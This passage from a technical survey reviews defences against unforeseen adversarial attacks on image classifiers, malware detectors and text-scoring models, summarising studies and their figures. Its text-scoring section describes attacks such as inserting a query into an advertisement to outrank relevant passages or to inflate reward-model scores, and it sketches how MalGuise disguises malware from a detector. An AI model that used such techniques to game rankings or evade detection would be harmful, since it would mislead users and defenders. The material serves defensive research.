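Changes that raised the average did not always raise the minimum. Dai and colleagues trained more networks on images that were similar to the originals by their perceptual estimate, varying one factor at a time. Adding a million generated images raised the average ratio to 69.14, above every model on the leaderboard, but left the minimum about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the minimum, entirely because of elastic warps. The minimum for every other attack type rose. Larger networks generally scored lower than smaller ones, although they usually score higher when the test uses the attack from training.

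The 16 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding of "worse than guessing" may not hold for later defences. It also depends on the number of labels. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so guessing is right 0.1% of the time, and all four adversarially trained networks in the table above exceed that under every attack at medium strength. But the best of the four is right on only 8.1% of images under its worst attack, which is too low to rely on.

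### Malware detectors

Classifiers outside vision have shown the same problem. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector that its operators retrain every month to keep up with new malware. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a small ResNet. They attacked it in two ways:

- PGD changes the pixels of that image, with full access to the network.
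- MalGuise edits the program itself. It reroutes function calls through an added section that contains instructions with no effect, so the program still does its damage. It sees only the detector's score and uses a tree search to choose which calls to reroute.

The study compared nine detectors: one without a defence, six trained on PGD (three training variants at two budgets) and two trained on MalGuise. Each went through five monthly updates in 2024, with thresholds set to flag 0.5%, 1% or 2% of harmless programs. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught before it was altered. Otherwise, a detector that missed a lot of malware could have looked robust because only the files that were easiest to detect remained to attack.

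The table gives the share of this malware that got past the detector after the attack.

| Detector trained on | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 2–5% (better two variants) | 70% (best variant) | No consistent improvement |
| PGD, 8/255 | Generally lower still | 9% (best variant) | No consistent improvement |
| MalGuise | 100% | 100% | 3–5% |

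The 70% and 9% are for the threshold that flags 2% of harmless programs, and the other figures are averages over months and thresholds. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. At the thresholds that flag 1% and 2% of harmless programs, MalGuise got past nearly all the PGD-trained detectors about as often as it got past the undefended one, or more often.

Protection carried over from a large budget to a small one. Detectors trained at 8/255 withstood PGD at 2/255, often better than detectors trained at 2/255 did. This is expected because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Detectors trained at 2/255 had no such advantage at 8/255, where one of the three variants missed all the malware.

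The two failures to transfer are not equally strong evidence. MalGuise produces programs that run, so it is the more realistic threat, but it succeeded against the undefended detector only 13% of the time. PGD training therefore had little room to improve on that result, and for some months and thresholds the comparison used fewer than 100 files. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector that reads raw bytes, so the low rate is due as much to this detector's design as to the attack. PGD's 100% success rate is unambiguous, but an attacker would still have to build a working program that produces the altered image.

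### Models that score text

A text-scoring model gives a passage a number instead of a label, and a program ranks passages by that number. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three types. Retrievers find passages that may answer a query, rerankers put those passages in order, and reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training. The attacker wants an irrelevant passage to outscore a relevant one, or a bad answer a good one, much as an attacker on a classifier wants the wrong label to outscore the right one.

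Some of the attacks misspell, duplicate or delete existing words, or replace them with words chosen using the model's gradients or words to which a language model assigns high probability in context. Other attacks leave the existing words unchanged and insert an unrelated sentence or the user's query. For example, someone who wants an advertisement to appear in search results could paste the query into it.

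Tamber and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of change, at low, medium and high strength, and tested it against the other attacks. Training on word edits or on small changes to the model's internal representation of words did not reliably stop attacks that insert content. They conclude that insertion exploits weaknesses these methods do not cover well. Training on word substitutions teaches the model to ignore small changes to a passage, but gives it no examples of passages with an entire sentence that does not belong.

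The attacks' success rates are harder to compare because the criteria for success differ. A word-editing attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds only if it lifts an irrelevant passage to first place, whereas a sentence insertion succeeds if it raises a relevant passage's score at all. An insertion can therefore count as a success without changing the ranking.

The study also illustrates the difference between holding out examples and holding out a family of transformations. Tamber and colleagues found that training on a combination of changes could protect better than training only on the attack used in the test. Protection therefore transferred between kinds of change, but the combination included both word edits and insertions. The researchers used separate sentences for training and testing, so the model had not seen the inserted test sentences, though it had been trained on other insertions.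 The combination left out only the swaps suggested by a language model, and these resemble the gradient-guided swaps it included.

The training examples used a single step of editing, while the test attacks could take up to 512 steps and score 256 candidates at each. Testing with smaller search budgets made the models look more robust than they were.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a classifier fails a held-out test, the developer needs to know why before changing the training. The attack may belong to a family of transformations left out of training, it may exceed the attack budget used in training, or the search during training may have missed damaging inputs that the transformations used in training could already produce.

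| Cause | What the tests show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing family | The classifier withstands the training attack but fails under small doses of another | Detectors trained on MalGuise let 3–5% of malware past under MalGuise and 100% under PGD at 2/255 |
| Budget too small | Accuracy holds up to the training budget and falls beyond it | The best detector trained on PGD at 2/255 let 2–5% past at that budget and 70% at 8/255 |
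| Weak search in training | A more thorough search finds failures inside the set and budget used in training | A hypothetical digit reader trained on rotations up to 15 degrees fails at 12.5 degrees, which its whole-degree search never tried |

The developer should first rerun the attack used in training, at the same budget but with a more thorough search. If this finds many new failures, the problem lies inside the declared set, and results from other families will be hard to interpret until it is fixed. If it finds few, the developer should repeat the attack while gradually raising the budget. Other families should be tested last, starting at low strength, because a failure at high strength could be due to either the strength or the unfamiliar family.

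Both causes can also occur together. Suppose the digit reader is right on 95% of images rotated by up to 15 degrees, 60% of images rotated by up to 25 degrees, and 40% of images with a slight shear. The drop at 25 degrees suggests that the training budget was too small, and the failure under shear suggests that training left out a family of transformations. Extending the training rotations to 25 degrees may fix the first problem but not the second.

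Before blaming the defence, the developer should also check whether people can still recognise the altered images. If they can't, the test budget is too large. If they can, but classifiers trained on the same attack also fail, the attack is hard for every classifier trained so far, and adding it to the training set of transformations may help little.

Each cause calls for a different change. If the search was too weak, the developer can add steps or random starts, or use a grid, without changing the transformation set. If the budget was too small, the developer can raise it, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The malware detectors trained at 8/255 caught 10 to 16 percentage points less unaltered malware than the undefended detector, while those trained at 2/255 caught at most 8 points less. If a family was missing, the developer has to add it to the set. That family then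 no longer counts as unforeseen, so the next test needs one that the developer has not yet used.

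## Training against several kinds of transformation at once

If a classifier fails because its training left out a family of transformations, the defender can add that family to S. The same weights must then work for both the old family and the new one, and training against one may make the classifier more vulnerable to the other. A defender can also widen S without listing more attacks, by training on all inputs that look similar to the original or on changes that a program has learned from examples.

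### The average attack or the worst one

Suppose S is a union of smaller sets S₁ to Sₙ, such as a norm ball and a range of rotations. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of training on such a union. Both search each set separately, which gives n altered versions of every image. Training then minimises either the average loss over these versions or the largest:

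$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in S_k(x)}L(f(x'),y),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_{k}\ \max_{x'\in S_k(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

The largest loss corresponds to the worst case for each image, in which the attacker picks the most damaging type of transformation. With either objective, the computation needed for the search grows in proportion to the number of types.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh combined per-pixel changes of up to 4/255 with an L1 ball, which limits the total change across all pixels. A network trained only on per-pixel changes had 16.4% accuracy against an attacker who could use either type. Training on the average raised this to 59.4%, and training on the worst type raised it to 61.1%. Networks trained and tested on a single type scored 71.0% for per-pixel changes and 66.2% for the L1 ball. A network tested against both types could not score above 66.2% without beating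 the one trained only on the L1 ball, and worst-type training came within about 5 points of that limit. When rotations and shifts replaced the L1 ball, averaging scored 65.2% and worst-type training 65.7%.

The result was much worse on MNIST with three norm balls (per-pixel, Euclidean and L1). Training on each ball separately worked well, but a network trained on all three was right on only about half the images. This was partly because PGD relies on gradients. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and the network learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which was the per-pixel budget. An attacker with a Euclidean budget can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD doesn't change that pixel. PGD therefore found few damaging inputs during training, while attacks that don't use gradients found many.

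### Choosing the type at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate searches are too narrow, because each one ignores the room that the other balls provide. Their method, multi steepest descent, chooses between the norms at every step of a single search:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
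2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in that norm. The per-pixel step moves every pixel equally far, the Euclidean step follows the gradient, and the L1 step changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients.
3. Project each result into the ball for its norm.
4. Keep whichever of the resulting images has the highest loss, and repeat.

The search can start in one ball and finish in another. All the candidate steps use the same gradient, so adding a norm requires more forward passes but no more backward passes.

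The table gives accuracy against an attacker who may use any of the three norms. The per-pixel, Euclidean and L1 budgets were 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, any norm | MNIST, any norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel changes only | 83.3% | 15.6% | 3.7% |
| Euclidean changes only | 90.2% | 27.5% | 0.4% |
| Worst type | 81.0% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
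| Average over types | 84.6% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 47.0% | 58.4% |

If every search were exact and training found the best weights, worst-type training would minimise the loss on the union, and averaging could not do better. Averaging did better on CIFAR-10, which suggests that part of the accuracy lost by training against a union comes from poor optimisation rather than from a conflict between the norms. The older methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, worst-type training passed 40% accuracy in a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while multi steepest descent passed 50% in about 40% of them.

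On CIFAR-10, the network trained with multi steepest descent scored 48.0% against per-pixel attacks alone and only a point less against all three norms together. It therefore withstood the other attacks on nearly every image where it withstood per-pixel ones. A network trained only on per-pixel changes scored 50.7% against per-pixel attacks, so training on the other two norms as well lowered that score by less than 3 points.

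The absolute figures are probably out of date because they come from a ResNet-18 trained without generated images. Training with such images has since added about 8 points to the accuracy of networks trained on a single norm. The MNIST figures also include results at a per-pixel budget where people relabelled at least a fifth of deliberately altered digits, so no classifier should be expected to score close to 100% at that budget.

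### When two goals conflict

Better optimisation cannot always recover the robustness lost by training against a union of transformation sets. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1, the strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features averages 0.2y, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier can use the strong feature alone and be right 95% of the time, or add up the weak features and be right about 98% of the time.

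An attacker who may change every feature by 0.4 can move the average of each weak feature from 0.2 to −0.2, so that they all point to the wrong label. The strong feature hardly changes. An attacker with a total budget of 2 can instead flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but this uses the whole budget and leaves the weak features unchanged.

No classifier withstands both attackers. When the true label is +1 and the attacker moves the weak features, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The inputs look exactly the same when the true label is −1 and the attacker flips the strong feature. Any answer is wrong in one of these two cases, so the classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%.

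Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for per-pixel changes combined with rotations and shifts. The attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. They stress that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The proof shows that robustness to one kind of transformation can conflict with robustness to another, and the smaller losses on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a partial conflict.

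A union of transformation sets also leaves out mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides the budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change on the same image. This reduced the accuracy of networks trained on per-pixel changes and rotations from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing per-pixel and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norm balls doesn't help the attacker, but splitting it between pixel changes and rotations can. A defender who expects images that are both rotated and noisy therefore has to include the combination in S.

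### Training on images that look alike

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, avoid listing attack types. Their transformation set contains every image within a fixed distance of the original, but they measure distance by an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The estimate, called LPIPS, compares the activations of a neural network, meaning the values that its layers compute, when it processes each image:

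$$S(x)=\{x':\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here φ(x) lists the activations from every layer. At each position in the image, the program first rescales the activations so that their squares sum to 1. Activations of 3 and 4, for example, become 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both gives the same rescaled values, so the distance at that position is 0. Swapping them gives 0.8 and 0.6, a distance of about 0.28.

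PGD is awkward here because there is no simple way to project an image back into this set. Laidlaw and colleagues instead maximise

$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x')-z_y(x')\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

where z denotes the classifier's scores. The first term is the amount by which a wrong label outscores the correct one. The second is zero inside the set and grows with distance outside it, and the program adjusts λ until the final image falls within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this search.

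On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual training gave 32.5% accuracy against an attacker who could choose per-pixel changes, Euclidean changes, warps, recolouring or JPEG artefacts for each image. It used none of these five during training. Training on Euclidean changes gave 12.3%, and training on per-pixel changes gave 0.5%.

However, the five attacks were not entirely unforeseen. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the perceptual set contains nearly all the successful Euclidean and warp attacks. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is just as useful because the developer did not have to program those attacks. To check that LPIPS tracks human vision, they asked online workers how noticeable seven types of attack were at various strengths. LPIPS agreed well with the answers.

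The set still excludes noticeable changes that do not alter the label, such as a sticker on a sign or a line drawn across a digit. Many real phishing tricks, such as deleting a logo, are of this kind.

### Penalising how far the features spread

Another approach keeps the original set S but trains the network to behave more consistently within it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask how much the worst-case loss can rise when the attacker uses a larger set T that contains S. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g that turns features into scores. The variation of h over a set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

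$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

If L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses under S and T, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constant σ limits how much g can amplify a difference in features, and ρ limits how much the loss can amplify a difference in scores. The worst version of an image in T and the worst version in S both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the greatest distance found in T. Their losses therefore differ by at most ρσ times that distance, and averaging over images gives the bound.

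This bound is no help in training, because the defender does not know T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function s exists, with V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor that the network could learn. The function must increase, and must approach 0 as its input does. Then

$$L_T(f)\ \le\ L_S(f)+\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

and the defender can lower the right-hand side by using S alone. For example, suppose ρ and σ are both 1, the variation over S is 0.2, and s triples its input. If the worst-case loss under S is 0.5, the loss under T is at most 1.1. Halving the variation lowers this limit to 0.8.

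The assumption can fail, for example when S contains only brightness changes, T also includes warps, and h responds only to shape. The variation over S is then 0, but a warp can change the features a lot. No expansion function s can bound that change, because s(0) must be 0.

Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and norm balls, under a condition on the weights. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each of two training sets and found that a linear function of V(h, S) with a fairly small slope bounded V(h, T). The measurements covered only per-pixel and Euclidean changes, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss.

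The training method, variation regularization, adds λ times the variation over S to the usual adversarial loss. For a norm ball, PGD moves two copies of each image at once to push their features as far apart as possible, so training takes more computation. In the experiments, h was the whole network and the features were its scores. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under warps | Accuracy under any attack |
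|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel, 8/255 | No | 82.83% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| Per-pixel, 8/255 | Yes | 72.91% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | No | 88.49% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | Yes | 85.21% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| Perceptual, 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 44.9% | 24.9% |
| Perceptual, 1 | No | 71.6% | 64.5% | 27.8% |
| Perceptual, 1 | Yes | 72.5% | 61.8% | 28.8% |

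"Any attack" means the worst of per-pixel changes, Euclidean changes of up to 1, warps and recolouring. The per-pixel limit was 12/255 in the first four rows and 8/255 in the others, and the perceptual rows use a larger network. Rows are therefore comparable only within each group. In the warp column of the first four rows, the attacker can also fall back on the attack used in training.

The penalty raised accuracy under the worst attack in every pair of rows, but it lowered the per-pixel network's clean accuracy by almost 10 points. Perceptual training at the smaller budget gave the best trade-off. With the penalty, that network's accuracy under the worst attack came within 3 points of the larger-budget network's 27.8%, and its clean accuracy was 13.5 points higher. It lost about 7 points each under per-pixel and Euclidean attacks, so the penalty shifted some protection from one attack type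 to another. Under the worst attack, even the best network in the table misclassifies more than 70% of images.

### Learning the set from examples

Some changes are easy to photograph but hard to write as a formula, such as a cloud passing over a street. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn S from pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. They train a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and outputs an altered image. The learned set is

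$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

For example, one number in the code might control the direction of the light and another its strength. The set of codes is a Euclidean ball, so PGD can search it, and randomized smoothing can certify predictions by adding random noise to the code.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, a second network maps both images in a pair to a code for the difference between them, and the generator learns to reconstruct the altered image from the original and the code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, so a ball of moderate radius contains most of them.

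A learned set may miss real changes, whereas a norm ball contains everything its formula allows. Wong and Kolter therefore test the learned set on pairs that the generator did not train on. For each pair, they search the ball for the code whose output is closest to the real altered image and record the remaining distance. In one experiment, with rotations, shifts and skews of MNIST digits, this distance averaged 0.11, compared with 0.54 for codes drawn at random. They also prove that better training of the autoencoder lowers the upper bound on this distance, although they note that such models rarely reach the theoretical optimum.

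They applied the method to common image corruptions on CIFAR-10 and to photographs of the same scenes under different lighting. Networks trained on the learned corruptions became more accurate on corrupted images, including those with corruptions outside the generator's training data.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also searches the settings of a generator for damaging inputs. The generator, called a model of natural variation, can be a known formula or a network learned from data. Wong and Kolter explain that the learned version translates between whole datasets, so a developer could use separate collections of daytime and night-time photographs, for example, instead of matched pairs. Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes tests that reuse a learned model on new datasets. Such reuse could save a developer from collecting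 altered images for each task.

All of this depends on the generator, and *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* requires an accurate model of how the data vary. Suppose a developer trains a generator on street signs in sun and shade, but has no pictures of signs in rain. No code produces rain, so the inner maximisation never includes it, and a certificate for the ball of codes does not cover it. The network may still classify signs correctly in rain, but the training does not ensure this.

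Testing on held-out pairs may not reveal the gap. If the generator makes shadows too faint, the distance to real shaded images will be large, and the developer will notice. But if the held-out pairs come from the same collection, they contain no rain either, and the generator can pass perfectly. A generator may also make the opposite error and produce signs too dark for anyone to read, so people should look at its most extreme outputs, as they would for a set written by hand.

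### One network for many budgets

A defender may know the type of attack but not its strength. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at per-pixel budgets from 0 to 8/255 and tested each at every budget. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the network trained at 1/255 scored 20.50% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 43.10% for the one trained at 8/255. The reverse mismatch reduced accuracy less. When tested at 1/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 80.27%, compared with 86.80% for the one trained at 1/255.

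In September 2026 they proposed a single network, the threat-conditional network, that takes the budget as a second input. A small added network turns the budget ε into two lists of numbers, Γ(ε) and B(ε), and uses them to adjust the features F(x) at several layers:

$$(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each training step draws a budget at random, gives it to the network as an input, and runs PGD at that budget. The addition increases the number of weights by 4.6%.

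The table compares this network with networks trained at exactly the budget used in each test, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

| Test budget | Matched training, PGD | Threat-conditional, PGD | Matched training, AutoAttack | Threat-conditional, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.51% | 66.36% | 56.07% | 54.66% |
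| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

Under PGD, the single network matches or beats four specialised ones. Hou and Liu claim the same for AutoAttack, but in their own results the single network does worse at every budget above 1/255. At 8/255 it trails by 6 points, and a wider version trails by 13 (24.47% against 37.51%). PGD therefore overstates the single network's robustness more than that of the specialised networks.

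The results also depend on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wider network, the threat-conditional network scored 21.82% under PGD at 8/255. A network with matched training scored 39.61%, and even one trained at half that budget scored 33.59%.

The operator has to set the network's budget without knowing the attacker's. If the operator sets it to zero and the attacker uses 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD falls from 45.16% to 11.68%. The safe choice is to keep the budget at 8/255, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 93.85% to 87.44%. That is still better than the 84.07% from ordinary training at 8/255, but ordinary training is more accurate under AutoAttack.

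The image experiments vary only the size of per-pixel changes, so they do not test the method against warps or rotations. Hou and Liu also tried the method on news articles with word substitutions of varying closeness. It outperformed every fixed-budget model at one intermediate setting, but a model trained on the loosest substitutions did better under the strongest attacks.

### Choosing by what is known of the attacker

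The most specific knowledge should determine the set, because every extra family makes training more expensive and may lower accuracy against the others.

| What the defender knows | Training method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses one of a few known norm balls per input | Multi steepest descent | Accuracy under each norm and under all of them, including attacks without gradients |
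| The attacker uses one of a few other known types per input | Worst-type and average training, keeping whichever does better on the union | Whether each search suits its type |
| The attacker combines known types | Training on the combinations | Whether people still give the extreme combinations the original label |
| The type is known but not the budget | Training at the largest budget that preserves labels | Loss of clean accuracy |
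| Examples of the change exist, but no formula | A learned set if the images come in pairs, or model-based training if they do not | New examples from a different source |
| The altered image must look almost unchanged | Perceptual training, with the variation penalty | Accuracy under each type, since the penalty can lower some |

A defender may be in more than one of these positions. For example, an ad blocker's developer might know that advertisers perturb pixels and also have screenshots of redesigned adverts. Training on both is sensible if validation shows that protection against either doesn't weaken too much. If an attacker may make visible changes of an unknown kind, no row of the table applies, and the defender has to rely on rejecting suspicious inputs and retraining as new attacks appear.

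## Abstaining and retraining when the transformations are unknown

A defender who does not know which changes an attacker will make still has to assume something about the attacker. If the attacker can replace any input with any other and the classifier must always answer, no single answer for the altered input can be right for every original. The same is true of a norm ball wide enough to let the attacker turn every digit flat grey.

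An attacker can reduce a classifier's accuracy to 0% even when it is judged by the true label of the image it receives. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of ordinary images still gets one in a thousand wrong, and an attacker who finds one of these errors can send that image every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues make this argument in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) and add that nobody may be able to predict the labels of inputs far from all the training data. They cite a study of real explicit images in which spammers had made obvious changes, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

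Some defenses assume that the attacker uses only transformations from a fixed set. A defender who cannot specify such a set can instead let the classifier refuse some inputs, learn from the attacker's attempts, or update the classifier after each new attack.

### Refusing to answer

Goldwasser and colleagues study a setting in which a developer trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the defender's algorithm then takes n genuine test inputs and replaces any number of them with inputs of the attacker's choice. The defender receives the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs h should classify.

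The defender wants to limit both the share of the batch that h answers wrongly and the share of genuine inputs, before the attacker replaced any, that the defender's rule would refuse. No defender can limit refusals in the altered batch, because an attacker who replaces every input may leave nothing that h can safely answer.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for a chosen limit e:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
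2. Consider every classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples. Find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet refused.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share e of the batch, refuse every input on which they differ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer the rest.

Each round refuses more than a share e of the batch, so a limit of 5% allows at most 20 rounds.

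For example, suppose each input is a number, and the true label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative elsewhere. If all the training numbers are labelled negative, h labels every input negative, but the positive interval could lie in any gap between two training numbers. Refusing every gap would mean refusing almost every new input. Now suppose 300 of 1,000 test numbers fall between 41.2 and 41.3, where there are no training numbers. A classifier that is positive only in that gap agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees on 300 test numbers, so Rejectron refuses them. With a limit of 5%, it accepts inputs in any gap that contains 50 test numbers or fewer. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so h misclassifies at most 50 of the accepted numbers. The defender needs the unlabelled batch because each of the 300 numbers might look normal by itself.

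The general proof is similar. It assumes that some classifier f of the chosen type labels every input correctly, including the attacker's. Then h makes no training errors, so f agrees with h on the training data and is one of the candidates in step 2. If h answered more than a fraction e of the batch incorrectly, f would disagree with h on all those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rarely refuses genuine inputs because it never refuses a training example, and genuine test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

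With probability at least 1 − δ, both quantities are at most

$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier with nine features and an offset has d = 10. With 100,000 training examples, an equally large test batch and δ = 0.01, the limits on wrong answers and on refusals of genuine inputs are both 5.9%. The defender can lower either limit by raising the other. For example, lowering the limit on wrong answers to 2% raises the limit on refusals to about 18%.

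These limits are too loose for most image classifiers. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has d = 785, so 60,000 training images give a limit of 66%, and reaching 6% takes about ten million. Neural networks usually have a much larger d. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some types of classifier, no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the limit therefore takes roughly four times as many training examples and test inputs.

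The guarantee also weakens if no classifier of the chosen type is perfect. If the best one is wrong on 2% of both ordinary and attacked inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that wrong answers and refusals of genuine inputs both stay below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler method on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and refuses any input that looks like a test input. The simulated attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and sent 3,000 copies of each, slightly changing one pixel in every copy. With a suitable threshold, the method refused few ordinary letters and made few errors. SelectiveNet, which learns when to refuse without seeing any test inputs, refused 24% of inputs in this test and still had an error rate of 77%. But thousands of near-identical images are easy to recognise as a group, so the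 experiment is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who uses many different errors.

### Detecting a change is nearly as hard as withstanding it

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered inputs one at a time, instead of classifying them correctly, can at most double the budget at which a defense is robust. Many researchers have tried this kind of detection, expecting it to be easier than classification. A detector is robust on an image at budget ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every version within distance ε. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never refuses and is robust at budget ε/2.

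If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector rejects an altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image. Such an image always exists, because the original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any such image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it must be correct.

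The construction is not a usable defence, because its search can take impractically long for a neural network. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that robustness today is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. A claim of 90% accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 by a classifier that can refuse inputs should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% at 4/255 by one that cannot.

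Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most designers had tested only against fixed attacks that were not built to avoid detection, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Certified defences fit the theory better. A classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 implies a detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best certified detector reached 37%.

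Rejectron is consistent with this result. Tramèr's construction searches over images that are not in the test batch, so it needs a detector whose decision on each image is fixed. Rejectron chooses which images to reject only after seeing the batch. It may accept an image that h misclassifies because too few test inputs were close to it, and the search could then copy the wrong label. Rejectron's guarantee also requires very large amounts of data for complex classifiers, so it is not an easy way around the difficulty of robust classification.

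The proof also requires a distance measure under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a sticker's size lacks this property, so detecting stickers might be much easier than classifying images that contain them.

### Learning from the attacker's attempts

An attacker who alters most of the inputs may cause the classifier to refuse most of them, which can make a service unusable. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) require the classifier to answer every time. Their learner is not given the transformation set S, but it can use an attack program. In the simplest case, the program is perfect. Given a classifier and a labelled example, it either returns a transformation from S that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

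The CycleRobust method goes through the training examples and runs the attack program on each one. Whenever an attack succeeds, it updates the classifier using the altered input and the original label. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that anyone can force the best possible learner to make when some classifier of the chosen type is always right. Suppose a malware detector flags a file if its suspicion score reaches a threshold, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. The learner can answer by majority vote among the thresholds that fit everything it has seen. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so after ten mistakes only the correct one is left. With 1,000 training files, CycleRobust would call the attack program at most about 10,000 times.

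Writing a perfect attack program still requires someone to specify S, and practical searches such as PGD miss some failures. The researchers therefore also consider a real attacker, who may be unskilled or may adapt to every update. If the defender learns of each successful attack and its true label, the same limit applies even if the defender never knows S. In the malware example, the attacker succeeds at most ten times.

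However, some classifier of the chosen type must withstand everything the attacker can do, which is impossible if the attacker may replace any input with any other. The Littlestone dimension must also be finite, and it is infinite for a threshold that can be any real number. In that case, Montasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee robustness against every possible S, even with a perfect attack program. They say their methods may not be easy to implement yet, so for neural networks the theory supports collecting successful attacks and training on them, but gives no useful limit on how many attacks there will be.

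### When the attacker must commit in advance

Some attackers choose a transformation before they see the input, as when someone prints a sticker to put on many different signs. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, measure the error under the single worst transformation:

$$\max_{T}\ \Pr\big[h(T(x))\neq y\big]$$

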